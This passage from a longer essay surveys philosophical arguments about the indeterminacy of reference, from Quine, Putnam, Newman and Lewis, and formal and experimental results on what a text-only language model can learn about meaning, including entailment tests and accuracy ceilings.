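The philosopher Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), tried to rule out translating "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" by looking at how words combine. In an example in the spirit of his argument, the linguist finds words for "white" and "tail". Shown a brown rabbit with a white tail, people assent to "white tail" but dissent from "white gavagai". We would expect this if gavagais are rabbits. But if gavagais are undetached rabbit parts, the tail is a white gavagai, so people should assent to "white gavagai" as well.

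A translator can save the odd reading by adding a rule, for instance that "white gavagai" applies only to parts of white rabbits. Evans thought that an account of a language should explain how speakers understand new combinations of words, and such a rule only protects the translation. Quine would probably have called this a matter of convenience. He knew that linguists prefer to translate short words as terms for whole, conspicuous things, but warned them not to mistake that preference for a law about how people speak. I think Evans has the better argument, because an account that explains combinations also predicts what people will say about new ones.

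Nimtz notes, however, that this kind of objection doesn't affect proxy functions. They replace the objects assigned to "white", "tail" and "gavagai" in a consistent way, so every combination of these words remains correct without an extra rule.

In a separate argument against proxy functions, Nimtz accepts Quine's premise that behaviour determines reference, but argues that behaviour involves more than the situations in which sentences are true. A hiker who shouts "A tiger!" is reacting to a particular region of his surroundings, which moves with the tiger. Nimtz concludes that a tiger's proxy must be in the same place as the tiger. This excludes numbers, the world minus the tiger, and the tiger's shadow, which is nearby but in a different place.

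Nimtz adds two more conditions. If people behave alike on two occasions, "tiger" should not apply to a nose on one and a whole animal on the other. And if a thing can have effects, its proxy must be able to have effects too, which excludes a tiger's centre of gravity. Very few rules meet all these conditions. "Tiger" might still apply to tigers, to their surfaces or to their textures, so he concludes that reference is at worst blurred.

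A follower of Quine could reply that the hiker's behaviour links the whole sentence "A tiger!" to a stimulation, and that swapping the objects that the words refer to does not change this link. To draw a conclusion about the word "tiger" itself, Nimtz needs the principle that such a word refers to something located in the region that prompts its use. This principle is plausible, but it is an assumption about reference, not an observation of behaviour. In a related objection, Bostrom argues that Quine has not shown that preserving the truth values of all sentences is enough to make an interpretation correct, since something might connect individual words to things directly.

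Even if Nimtz is right, his conditions are of little use to a text-only learner. It can assume that people who write "A tiger!" are reacting to something near them, but it can't check what is there.

### Unique up to isomorphism

Werning, in *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2004), tries to refute Quine with a proof. He starts from the stimulus meanings of observation sentences, which Quine accepts, and asks whether they determine the meanings of the words in those sentences. He makes three assumptions:

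- The meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.
- Two expressions have the same meaning exactly when exchanging them never changes the meaning of a larger expression.
- Expressions with the same meaning belong to the same grammatical category.

A theorem by the logician Wilfrid Hodges then implies that there is only one way, up to isomorphism, to extend the meanings of the observation sentences to their parts. But two assignments of meaning are isomorphic whenever they make the same expressions synonymous.

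Kupffer's *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?* (2008) shows that facts about which words are synonymous can leave the words' meanings undetermined. Kupffer imagines a language with two names, a and b, and two predicates, P and Q. Its four sentences have pieces of fruit as their meanings. Pa and Pb mean the apple in a bowl, and Qa and Qb mean the pear. Exchanging a and b never changes which fruit a sentence means, so they are synonymous, but exchanging P and Q does, so they are not. This settles which words are synonymous but not what a or P means. Any meaning will do for a and b as long as they share it, and any two different meanings will do for P and Q.

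The same gap separates Languages 1 and 2, and Werning doesn't claim to close it. He doesn't challenge the inscrutability of reference, and he accepts that meanings in his sense do not determine what words refer to.

Kupffer argues that the proof doesn't even settle synonymy for the whole language, because two words may be interchangeable in every observation sentence and still differ in a sentence of another kind. He then uses the same method to support Quine. "Bachelors are unmarried men" and "bachelors are bachelors" plausibly make the same contribution to any observation sentence that contains them. If the stimulus meanings of observation sentences are the only facts about meaning, then treating the pair as synonymous and treating it as not synonymous are both consistent with all the facts. Someone who thinks there are other facts about meaning can reject this conclusion, so Kupffer's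 argument, like Quine's, depends on what one counts as evidence.

### A matter of degree

Bostrom suggests that indeterminacy of translation comes in degrees, and he proposes two ways to measure it. One is by which sentences it affects, since it might be confined to abstract theory or extend to everyday remarks. The other is by how much we would have to change our notion of meaning to remove the conflict. Quine's remedy, which makes meaning relative to a translation manual, is so drastic that Bostrom would call the result a different concept. If we only had to treat a few expressions as unexpectedly ambiguous, our notion of meaning would survive almost intact.

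The size of the language matters too. Bostrom imagines languages with only a few sentences, like those of very small children, in which every sentence is closely tied to what people can observe. These leave no room for compensating changes. As the vocabulary grows, more than one translation may become stable, and translators who started in different places would then end up with different manuals. Bostrom thinks the indeterminacy is modest at worst and mostly affects abstract talk, but he offers no measurement to support this.

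His question about degree is also useful for words. If Nimtz is right, the linguist still has to choose between tigers and their surfaces, but that choice would hardly ever affect what anyone does. The text-only learner's uncertainty can be much more serious. A traveller who didn't know whether "a" named Rome or Oslo could easily book a flight to the wrong city.

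## Does the same argument apply to human speakers?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the usual explanations of what attaches words to things fail for a language's own speakers, as well as for outsiders like Quine's linguist. They fail even though each speaker seems to know what he or she means by "gavagai". Putnam proved that even if speakers had somehow settled, for every sentence of their language, in which possible situations it would be true, this would still leave open what their words refer to.

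### Cats and cherries

Putnam's example is the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He divides possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, into three kinds. He then defines two new words, "cat*" and "mat*", which apply to different things in different kinds of world.

| Kind of world | "cat*" applies to | "mat*" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
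| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true | true, because a cherry is on a tree |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true | true, because a cat is on a mat |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false | false, because no cherry is on a quark |

(Quarks are particles far smaller than an atom, so a cherry can't sit on one.) The last two columns agree in every row. Our world is of the first kind, so people who used "cat" and "mat" to mean cat* and mat* would be talking about cherries and trees, but their sentence would be true in exactly the same circumstances as ours.

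Ordinary English has harmless cases where two sentences are true in the same circumstances although their corresponding words differ in meaning. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, give the example of "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim". They also doubt that anyone could build an example like Putnam's by changing what only one word refers to. In the first kind of world, "cat" can refer to cherries because "mat" refers to trees.

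Putnam's two definitions preserve the truth value of only the one sentence. "Some cats purr" would be false in our world if "cat" referred to cherries and "purr" kept its meaning. To preserve the truth values of all sentences in a language, he has to reinterpret all its words together.

### The theorem

Putnam's theorem covers any language whose predicates have an interpretation in every possible world. As long as some predicate applies to some things and not to others in at least one world, there is a different interpretation that makes the same sentences true in every world.

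The proof relabels the objects of one world at a time:

1. Take a world j. The original interpretation I gives each predicate Fᵢ a set Rᵢⱼ of the objects in that world, or a set of pairs if Fᵢ expresses a relation such as "is on".
2. If some predicate applies to some of the objects but not all, choose a relabelling Pⱼ that changes which objects it applies to. For "is a cat", swapping one cat with one cherry is enough. If there is no such predicate, leave the world alone.
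3. Let the new interpretation J give each predicate Fᵢ the relabelled set Pⱼ(Rᵢⱼ) in that world.

Within each world, the new structure is isomorphic to the old one, so the same sentences are true in both. But J differs from I wherever the relabelling changed what a predicate applies to. Since each world can have its own relabelling, "cat" may apply under J to cherries in one world and to cats in another.

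The theorem assumes much more information than a text-only learner has. If the learner knew in which possible worlds each sentence was true, it could tell Language 1 from Language 2, which disagree when both cities are warm. It still couldn't rule out the language in which "a" names Oslo and "warm" applies to a city whenever the other city is warm.

### "Just more theory"

Putnam considers two sorts of constraint that might narrow the choice. *Operational constraints* connect sentences with observations. For example, speakers should accept "Current is flowing" when the needle of a meter moves. *Theoretical constraints* apply to the whole body of sentences that speakers accept, such as the requirement that it be simple and consistent. Azzouni, in *Putnam version*, says that theoretical constraints are usually a set of sentences with fixed truth values, and concludes that they can do little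 by themselves to fix reference. Both sorts of constraint bear on which sentences to accept. J makes exactly the same sentences true as I, so it satisfies the constraints equally well.

An obvious reply is that cats cause people to say "cat", while cherries don't. Putnam answered that putting a causal theory of reference into our account of the world is, in words that Abbott and Hauser quote, "just adding more theory". Suppose we accept the sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'". Under I, this is true because "cause" applies to pairs such as the cat Tibbles and someone's utterance of "cat". Suppose the relabelling swaps Tibbles with a cherry and leaves the utterance unchanged. Under J, "cats" applies to the cherry, among other things, and "cause" applies to the pair of the cherry and the utterance. The sentence is still true, so it gives us no reason to reject J. Adding "and by 'cause'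 we mean real causation" doesn't help, because those words also have a different interpretation under J.

Putnam later explained that he meant the argument as a reductio, which refutes a view by drawing an absurd consequence from it (quoted in Holliday, *New Philosophy for a New Millennium*). He did not conclude that nobody can talk about cats. His target was *metaphysical realism*, the view that the world is a fixed collection of objects independent of our minds and has exactly one true and complete description. Metaphysical realists think that even the best possible theory might be false. Putnam replied that some interpretation will always make such a theory true, and that the realist can't explain why that interpretation would be wrong. Quine, by contrast, accepted that reference is indeterminate.

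### Newman's objection

The core of the argument is older and doesn't need possible worlds. The mathematician Max Newman used it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. Russell had held that we know only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things or the relations are. *Is Structure Not Enough* sets out the theorem behind Newman's objection. Given a structure, any collection with the right number of members has relations with that structure among its members.

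Suppose a sealed box holds two gloves and a hat, and a note with it reads "Some relation puts the three things in this box in order, from first to last". Logicians count any set of ordered pairs as a relation, so any three things have six relations that put them in order, one for each possible order. We can therefore learn only the number of things in the box from the note.

The note would be informative if it named the relation. If it read "ordered by weight", for example, we could open the box and find that this was false because the gloves weighed the same. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell could already answer Newman this way, because he held that we perceive some relations. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) separates two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that there are some relations with a certain pattern,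 so we know only how many objects there are. On the second, we know the pattern that the relations among the objects actually form, so we know a great deal, though not which object is which.

Given enough things, some set of relations among them will match any pattern of words. Critics of Bender and Koller who hope that a match in structure could connect words to the world therefore have to say which relations count, and why. They can't appeal to perception, as Russell could, because a text-only learner perceives none of these relations.

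### Does a constraint have to be a sentence?

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), the American philosopher David Lewis argues that Putnam refuted only one theory of reference. He begins with a detective who says that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other. The new name refers to whoever did those things, if anyone did. This works because "did" and the detective's other words already refer. Lewis then imagines introducing the entire vocabulary this way, so that every word refers to whatever makes the whole theory true. He calls this *global descriptivism*. There would then be no older words to rely on, so almost any consistent theory would be true of almost any world that contained enough things. Lewis concludes that descriptions alone can't determine what words refer to.

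A text-only learner is in much the same position as someone who has to introduce all the words at once, because it sees each word described only by the others.

Lewis thinks there must be some further constraint, and he rejects Putnam's claim that any such constraint would be just more theory. An interpretation has to conform to the constraint, which is different from making our sentences about the constraint true. Bread nourishes people who have no theory of nutrition, and it would still nourish them if we reinterpreted the word "nourish". Similarly, if causation fixes reference, then J is wrong because cherries do not cause people to say "cat", even though J makes the sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" true.

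Putnam can ask what fixes the reference of the words in this reply, and he can ask again after every answer. Lewis grants that nobody can win an argument under those rules, but the answer may still be correct. He traces the appeal of the "just more theory" objection to the idea, which he rejects, that we make our words refer by deciding how they will refer. If we did, every constraint on reference would be something we say or think, and so one more piece of theory.

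Putnam used the phrase "magical theory of reference" for the view that one correspondence between words and things simply is the right one, whatever our intentions and the constraints on our theories. Holliday reports that by 1993 the philosopher Ernest Sosa thought each side was assuming what the other denied. Lewis is right that obeying a rule is different from having a true description of it, but this distinction shows only that something *could* fix reference. He believes that something does because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible. That is persuasive about people, who plainly do talk about cats and are sometimes wrong about them, but much less so about a language model, because whether its words refer is the question in dispute.

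Lewis points out that using our thoughts to explain what our words mean only moves the problem, because something must then determine what the thoughts are about. He says this even though he would prefer to start with thoughts.

### Causes

Many philosophers think causation is the missing constraint. On their view, "cat" refers to cats because causal chains run from cats to the people who use the word. This fits the ordinary picture of how children learn words, and it rules out "cat" referring to cherries.

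The causal chain behind a use of "cat" includes the cat, but also the light from its fur, a pattern on the speaker's retina, and the parent who taught the speaker the word. A causal theory of reference has to specify which of these links is the referent. Nimtz's conditions on what counts as a tiger's proxy, such as being in the same place as the tiger, help, but they are further assumptions about reference. Numbers are even harder for a causal theory to explain, because the number seven doesn't cause anyone to say "seven".

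Lewis himself thinks that causal theories work often but not always, and that a description sometimes does better. He therefore prefers to put the causes into the descriptions. His "beech tree" might refer to whatever is, in a certain way, the causal source of his uses of the term. He admits that this version is just more theory, so he needs another kind of constraint.

### Natural referents

Lewis found one in a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists without being one himself. The suggestion is that some things and classes are better suited to be referents than others, because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis calls these *eligible*. His example of a poor candidate is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Among classes, he ranks silver things above metal things,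 metal things above green things, and green things above "grue" things. ("Grue" is a philosopher's invention that applies, roughly, to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.)

The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making what we say true and giving our words eligible referents. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes eligibility as an addition to Fit, which is how well an interpretation matches sentences with the contents they should have. All of Putnam's reinterpretations fit equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on eligibility. We have to consider the eligibility of the whole interpretation, because cherries are a natural class and so are an eligible referent for "cat". But if "cat" applies to cherries, then "purrs" has to apply to the cherries that have replaced purring cats, and nothing else distinguishes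 those from other cherries.

van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, criticises what Lewis has to believe for this to work, namely that classes are real and also divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Putnam called such talk "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physics already claims to discover which properties are special.

Even those who accept the division may find that it settles too little about what words refer to. Lewis himself remarks that Quine's rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem hardly less eligible than rabbits. Williams (2005) defends eligibility against the charge of being ad hoc by deriving it from three independently supported ideas, but then argues that it has severe limitations.

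Lewis's measure of eligibility is a likely source of trouble. The properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, are the most eligible, and other classes are less eligible the longer their definitions in terms of those properties. A definition of "cat" in these terms would be enormously long. If some reinterpretation of English as a language about numbers had shorter definitions, it could count as more eligible on this measure, which would mean that we have always been talking about numbers.

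### Which rescue is open to a text-only learner?

If nothing fixes what human speakers' words refer to either, language models have no special defect. But this defense of language models has consequences that are hard to accept. Nimtz points out that "Gene Kelly was the greatest dancer ever" would then be about Mount Everest as much as about Gene Kelly, and so would the thought it expresses. *The Price of Inscrutability* raises a further problem for reasoning. Permutation arguments can also let a word's reference change from one moment to the next, but someone who reasons that all cats are animals, that Tibbles is a cat, and that Tibbles is therefore an animal relies on "cat" keeping the same reference throughout.

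The defence also wouldn't remove the difference between the octopus and the islanders. Putnam's relabelling changes how we describe what islander A does when she picks up a coconut, but it doesn't make the octopus any better at identifying one.

One can also avoid the problem by saying that there is nothing more to reference than trivial truths such as "'cat' refers to cats". Nimtz thinks this sidesteps indeterminacy instead of solving it. For a language model, the question then becomes whether its "cat" is the same word as ours.

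If human words refer to things because of causal contact with them, a text-only learner has a problem that people don't have, since it has never been in contact with a cat. In Putnam's story of a brain in a vat, a computer feeds the brain all its experiences, and the brain has no causal connection with Vienna. Lewis describes how a causal theorist could say that the brain's word "Vienna" refers to the part of the computer program that produces its uses of the word. A language model's "Vienna" need not refer to a pattern in its training text in the same way, because people who have dealt with Vienna wrote some of that text, so a causal chain leads back to the city. On some causal-historical accounts, this may be enough for the model's word to refer to Vienna. The model still wouldn't learn from this which city that was, since, as Lewis points out, a constraint can hold without anyone knowing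 that it does.

Eligibility looks more promising for the model because it depends on the referents, not on the speaker's contact with them. If cats are a natural class, they are just as natural when a program produces the word "cat". But eligibility only helps us choose between interpretations that differ in naturalness. It counts against the stranger language, which Quine's linguist couldn't rule out, but it doesn't help with Languages 1 and 2, because Rome is no more natural than Oslo and warm things are no more natural than cold ones.

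A learner could also build naturalness into its prior probabilities. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* discusses a similar idea, that we may reasonably generalise a property from observed to unobserved cases if the property is natural and we have no evidence against doing so. Suppose the learner halves a language's prior probability for each extra symbol its definitions need. Languages 1 and 2 need the same number of symbols, and the stranger language needs ten more. The learner then gives Languages 1 and 2 a probability of about 49.98% each and the stranger language about 0.05%. All three languages produce the same text, so reading it never changes these probabilities.

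The prior has practically eliminated the stranger language, and if Lewis is right about reference, that is the correct result. But the count of symbols depends on which words the learner treats as basic. If the learner had a single basic symbol for "is a city whose counterpart is warm" and had to define "warm" from it, the stranger language might be the shorter one. Lewis would say that which properties are basic depends on nature, not on the learner's vocabulary. A learner that started with the wrong ones, and so preferred the stranger language by a thousand to one, would still prefer it by the same odds after reading every text the speakers ever wrote.

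## What can be proved about recovering meaning from text?

A text-only learner can't tell whether it is reading Language 1 or Language 2, but it can learn that "a is warm" and "a is not warm" are never both true. Knowing relations like this is a large part of understanding a language. Several researchers have tried to prove how much a perfect learner could recover of these relations. Their answers depend on what they assume about the text and what they count as its meaning.

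### Learning from equations

In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller argued that a learner who read all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, would never learn what the programs do when run. They allowed that tests might help. A Python programmer, for instance, might write "x = 3" and then "assert x == 3", which stops the program with an error if x is not 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a reader can learn from them which expressions have the same value. English has similar sentences, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

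*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* turns this into a formal question by giving the learner a generous amount of help. The learner may pick any two expressions e and e′ and any context κ, which is the text to their left and right, and it receives a correct answer:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in context κ, and 0 otherwise

No real text contains all these answers. If the learner fails even with them, ordinary assertions won't be enough either.

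The learner only has to *emulate* the language, which doesn't require naming the values of expressions. Emulation takes two programs. The first turns every expression into a code and can make queries to do so. The second takes the codes of two expressions and a context, and must decide without any queries whether the expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages is emulatable if one such pair of programs works for every language in the class.

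A language is *strongly transparent* if every expression has the same value in every context where it makes sense. The language of simple sums is strongly transparent, because "2+6" equals 8 wherever it occurs. Python isn't, because the value of a variable x depends on what an earlier line assigned to it.

The class of all strongly transparent languages is emulatable, and the proof gives a method that uses two programs. The first tries every possible string in a fixed order, shortest first, until one equals the given expression. That string's position in the order is the expression's code. For both "2+6" and "4+4" the string is "8", so they get the same code, while "2+5" gets the code for "7". The search always ends because the expression itself is on the list. The second program only checks whether two codes match. A longer version of the argument covers other relations, such as entailment,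 but the codes become enormous tables.

Nothing in the codes shows which number "8" stands for. If the numerals stood for different numbers and "+" for a correspondingly different operation, the learner would get the same answers and produce the same codes. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* accepts this. If understanding a word means identifying the object it refers to, a learner without grounding can't understand words. Emulation captures only relations between expressions, which belong to inferential meaning.

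### A hidden number

For languages that aren't strongly transparent, emulation can be impossible. The proof uses a family of languages in which the symbol M stands for a hidden number m, which differs between languages and is infinite in one of them. Each program defines a function that checks whether a written number n is less than M. The program then prints either the function's result or the word "True". The learner has to decide whether the function call and "True" have the same value, which they do when n is less than m.

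Suppose the learner is given a language in which m is infinite. It queries n = 10, n = 500 and n = 1,000, and each time the answer is that the function's result equals "True". Eventually it must stop querying and produce its codes. If m had been 1,001, it would have received the same answers and produced the same codes. But when n is 5,000, the two expressions have the same value if m is infinite and different values if m is 1,001. The second program has the same codes in both cases, so it must be wrong about one of them. Therefore, no pair of programs can emulate the whole family.

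This problem is milder than the one with Languages 1 and 2, which no amount of text can solve. A learner that knew m could run every program, so each language in the family is emulatable by itself. If m is finite, the learner can find it by asking enough questions, but no finite number of questions can establish that m is infinite. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 questions are enough, because each can halve the range of possible values.

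The theorem covers an artificial family of languages, and nobody has proved the same for English. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* only sketches how the argument might apply to English, using short texts such as "There is a number. Five is less than it."

### Writers who disagree

An appendix to the same work describes a case in which assertions don't even settle whether two sentences are equivalent. Real text comes from many writers with different beliefs. Suppose the learner is told that two sentences are equal whenever at least one writer gives them the same truth value. Suppose also that the whole community counts a sentence as true if at least one writer believes it. Ann and Bob are the only writers, and their two sentences are "The bridge is open" and "The road is clear".

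| | Ann (bridge, road) | Bob (bridge, road) | Community (bridge, road) | Does any writer equate them? | Are they equivalent for the community? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | false, false | false, false | false, false | yes | yes |
| Case 2 | false, false | false, true | false, true | yes | no |

Ann always equates the two sentences, so the learner gets the answer "yes" in both cases and can't tell whether the sentences are equivalent for the community.

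This depends on how few questions the language allows. If the language also had a sentence that everyone accepts, such as "One equals one", the learner could compare the other two sentences with it. In case 2, Bob equates "The road is clear" with "One equals one", but nobody equates "The bridge is open" with it, so the learner would discover the difference.

### A model trained on equations

The positive theorem allows a learner to choose its questions and search without a time limit, which a language model can't do. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether a model could still learn equivalence by predicting text. Their language consisted of logical formulas built from T, F, ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ¬ ("not"). They trained a small model, similar to GPT-2, on 819 million strings such as "(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F)", in which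 both sides have the same truth value. T and F never stood alone on one side, so no string stated directly that a formula was true.

Wu and colleagues then froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations. The classifier judged whether two new formulas had the same truth value and was right 98.8% of the time. A classifier that could combine information from every position in the formula reached 100%. With an untrained model, both classifiers stayed at about 50%.

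Accuracy fell to chance when the training text left out trivial equations, which have the same formula on both sides. It was 92.7% when the text included them but left out a reversed copy of each equation. So the text had to include examples of how the equals sign works, even though every string in it was true.

The trained model could also fill in the blank in strings such as "formula = (T ∧ _)", and it chose correctly between T and F 97% of the time. This accuracy doesn't show that it had learned what T means. If T meant false, F meant true, and the signs for "and" and "or" swapped meanings too, every equation would still hold, so the training text would be the same. The model would give the same answers and be just as accurate. These two readings of the language are another pair like Languages 1 and 2.

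In a second version of the language, (¬T) reverses the meaning of T in a neighbouring part of the formula, so the language is no longer strongly transparent. The simple classifier's accuracy fell to 79.9%. The more flexible one averaged 82.5%, though one of its five training runs failed completely. This drop shows that the language was harder for the model to learn, but it doesn't confirm the impossibility theorem, which concerns whole families of languages rather than a single one.

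English isn't strongly transparent either, because "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, although both names refer to the same man. Wu and colleagues found no sign that GPT-2 or BERT, another early language model, represented this distinction. Both models are so old that this result doesn't show what current models represent.

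### What speakers leave out

Most writing contains few equations. A 2022 theorem about *entailment* relies instead on people's tendency not to say what their readers already know. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

The idea is easiest to see with uniformly truthful speakers, who are equally likely to say anything they believe. Suppose a writer is equally likely to have no cat, one cat or two. At each step, they can write "I have no cat", "I have a cat" or "I have two cats", as long as it is true, or they can stop. A writer with two cats has three truthful choices, and the others have two each. This gives the following probabilities:

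- "I have two cats", then "I have a cat": 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
- "I have two cats", then stop: 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
- "I have a cat", then "I have two cats": 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
- "I have a cat", then stop: (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) + 1/27 = 13/108

The first two are equal because anyone who has truthfully written "I have two cats" can always add "I have a cat". The last two differ because a writer with one cat can write "I have a cat" and stop there, but can't truthfully add "I have two cats". A reader who knew only these probabilities and how the writers chose their sentences could work out that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", and that the reverse doesn't hold.

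Real people rarely add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats", because it would be pointless. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who follow principles of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. They prefer sentences that are informative and easy to produce. If x is what they have already said and w is what they believe, the probability that they say y next is

P(y | x, w) ∝ exp(information that y adds after x − cost of y)

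The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A sentence that x entails adds no information, and neither does stopping. How likely speakers are to add such a sentence, compared with stopping, therefore depends only on costs. We can measure the effect of these costs by looking at how often people repeat a sentence, because repetition adds no information either. With $ for the end of the text, the test for whether x entails y is

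P(xy) / P(x$) = P(yy) / P(y$)

Suppose people who have written "I have a cat" are a hundred times as likely to stop as to repeat it. If those who have written "I have two cats" are also a hundred times as likely to stop as to add "I have a cat", the ratios match and the test indicates entailment. After "I have a dog", people might be only ten times as likely to stop as to add "I have a cat", so the ratios differ and "I have a dog" does not entail "I have a cat".

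*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a correction to the theorem. The test can be wrong because the ratios can also match when the second sentence nearly contradicts the first, meaning that the two are rarely true together.

The more general theorem about relations between sentences, described earlier, doesn't require speakers of this kind. But it shows only when a way of reading entailment from the text distribution exists. It doesn't provide a method or guarantee that a computer could carry one out. It also determines meanings only up to isomorphism. If "cat" meant dog, and people owned no dog, one dog or two with the same probabilities as for cats, the fractions in the list and the entailments would stay the same.

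### Entailment in real text

Applying the test by counting sentences in a corpus would be impractical. In a calculation published with the theorem, the estimated requirement was about ten billion training sentences for four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. Language models can do better because they also estimate probabilities for sentences absent from their training data. Merrill and colleagues took these estimates from models ranging from GPT-2 to the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters. They applied the test to large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment.

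The test distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, and it generally worked better with models that were better at predicting text. But it worked in the opposite direction from the theory, which predicts that speakers avoid entailed sentences. The models tended to give those sentences higher probabilities than other sentences. The predicted direction worked better only for some constructions, such as sentences that differed in their use of "and" and "or".

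To find out why, Merrill and colleagues searched books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences did, depending on the source. They estimated that speakers who avoid redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000 sentences. About 44% of the sentences they found were repetitions, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. In one repetition, a reviewer who had complained about finding a lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon."

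Merrill and colleagues suggest the reversal occurs because giving reasons makes a conclusion easier to take in, so writers often state the conclusion afterwards even though it adds nothing new. Another possible explanation is that people repeat themselves in case a reader misses something. If so, repeating the first sentence several times within the test should have restored the predicted direction, but it didn't. Merrill and colleagues haven't explained why some constructions still follow the original theory, and they allow that the models may be estimating the probabilities badly.

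Text therefore carries information about entailment, but how to extract it depends on how people write. Merrill and colleagues knew to reverse the test only because their sentence pairs were labeled. A text-only learner would have to discover the need to reverse it some other way.

### What a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell study what a speaker means on a particular occasion. In their equation H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U), M is the intended meaning, U is the utterance and C is the context. Suppose customers at a bar want tea, coffee, beer or wine equally often, but only ever ask for "something hot" or "something cold". Each request leaves two equally likely drinks, so H(M | U) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the customers also point at what they want, no uncertainty remains, so H(M | U, C) is 0 and I(M; C | U), the information the context supplies, is 1 bit.

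Cheng and Cotterell use a standard result called Fano's inequality to turn this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Suppose a barman guesses the drink from the request alone and is right with probability p. To tell a colleague what the customer really wanted, he could first say whether his guess was right. This takes H₂(p) bits on average, where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. If he was wrong, he also has to say which of the other drinks it was. This happens with probability 1 − p and takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits, where |M| is the number of possible meanings. Together, the two messages have to remove all the uncertainty that the request left:

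H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(|M| − 1)

The largest p that satisfies this inequality is the ceiling on accuracy. With four drinks and 1 bit of uncertainty, the ceiling is about 0.81. But a barman who hears "something hot" can only choose between tea and coffee, so his accuracy can't exceed 0.5.

The ceiling is so high because the inequality depends only on the amount of uncertainty, not on how it is spread. If "something hot" meant tea 81% of the time and each of the other three drinks about 6% of the time, the phrase would also leave 1 bit of uncertainty, and a barman who always served tea would be right 81% of the time. A system can therefore score far below the ceiling even if nobody could do better.

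### Subtitles and colour chips

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the bound on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances each had a fixed meaning. The other five revealed nothing about the meaning without the context. They created six languages that differed in how often speakers used the fixed utterances, and trained small neural networks to recover the meaning. The networks' best scores stayed below the bound in every language, as the theorem requires. The bound can be loose here too. If speakers use the fixed utterances 60% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 64%, but the bound is just over 80%.

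In the Chinese subtitle test described earlier, the rule of copying the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guessing "I" is correct for every line that keeps its pronoun and about a quarter of the 20.3% that drop it. Cheng and Cotterell compared this rule with classifiers trained on the internal representations of six language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. None of the classifiers did considerably better than the rule, even those for the three models that had also trained on images.

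The calculated maximum of about 93% may not be a real limit for these models. Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 possible forms, twelve pronouns and the gap. This ignores any clues the models could read in the rest of the line, so a better model might in principle exceed the maximum. Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context also includes the earlier conversation. A model that read the whole script would have more information than one that saw a single line.

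The last test used 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player describes one of three colour chips and the other has to pick it. Cheng and Cotterell kept only the rounds in which the second player chose correctly. Using the same six models, they tried to recover the colour from the description alone, without the other two chips. They represented colours as points in a cube with sides of length 1, and counted an answer as correct if it was less than 0.2 from the target. They calculated a ceiling of 70%, and no model reached it.

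This ceiling has a weaker basis than the others. Cheng and Cotterell divide the continuous range of colours into regions around widely spaced points so that they can apply Fano's inequality. They assume that a guess close enough to the true colour identifies the right region, but a close guess can fall just across a boundary.

The resulting formula can set the ceiling too low. Suppose the possible meanings are the points on a line from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the speaker says only which half the point is in. A listener who guesses the middle of that half is never off by more than 1/4. For that tolerance, the regions centre on 0, 1/2 and 1, and the formula limits the listener's success rate to about 77%, although the listener succeeds every time. The 70% for colours is therefore not a proven limit. The bound for a finite list of meanings, such as drinks or pronouns, doesn't have this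 problem.

The systems in all these tests learned from labelled utterances. If someone swapped tea with beer and coffee with wine in every label at the bar, the uncertainty, the ceiling and the best possible accuracy would stay the same, but a system trained on those labels would take "something hot" to mean beer or wine. The bound limits how well a listener can interpret a single utterance, and it applies equally to every such mapping from words to things.

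## When does pattern alone settle which word matches which?

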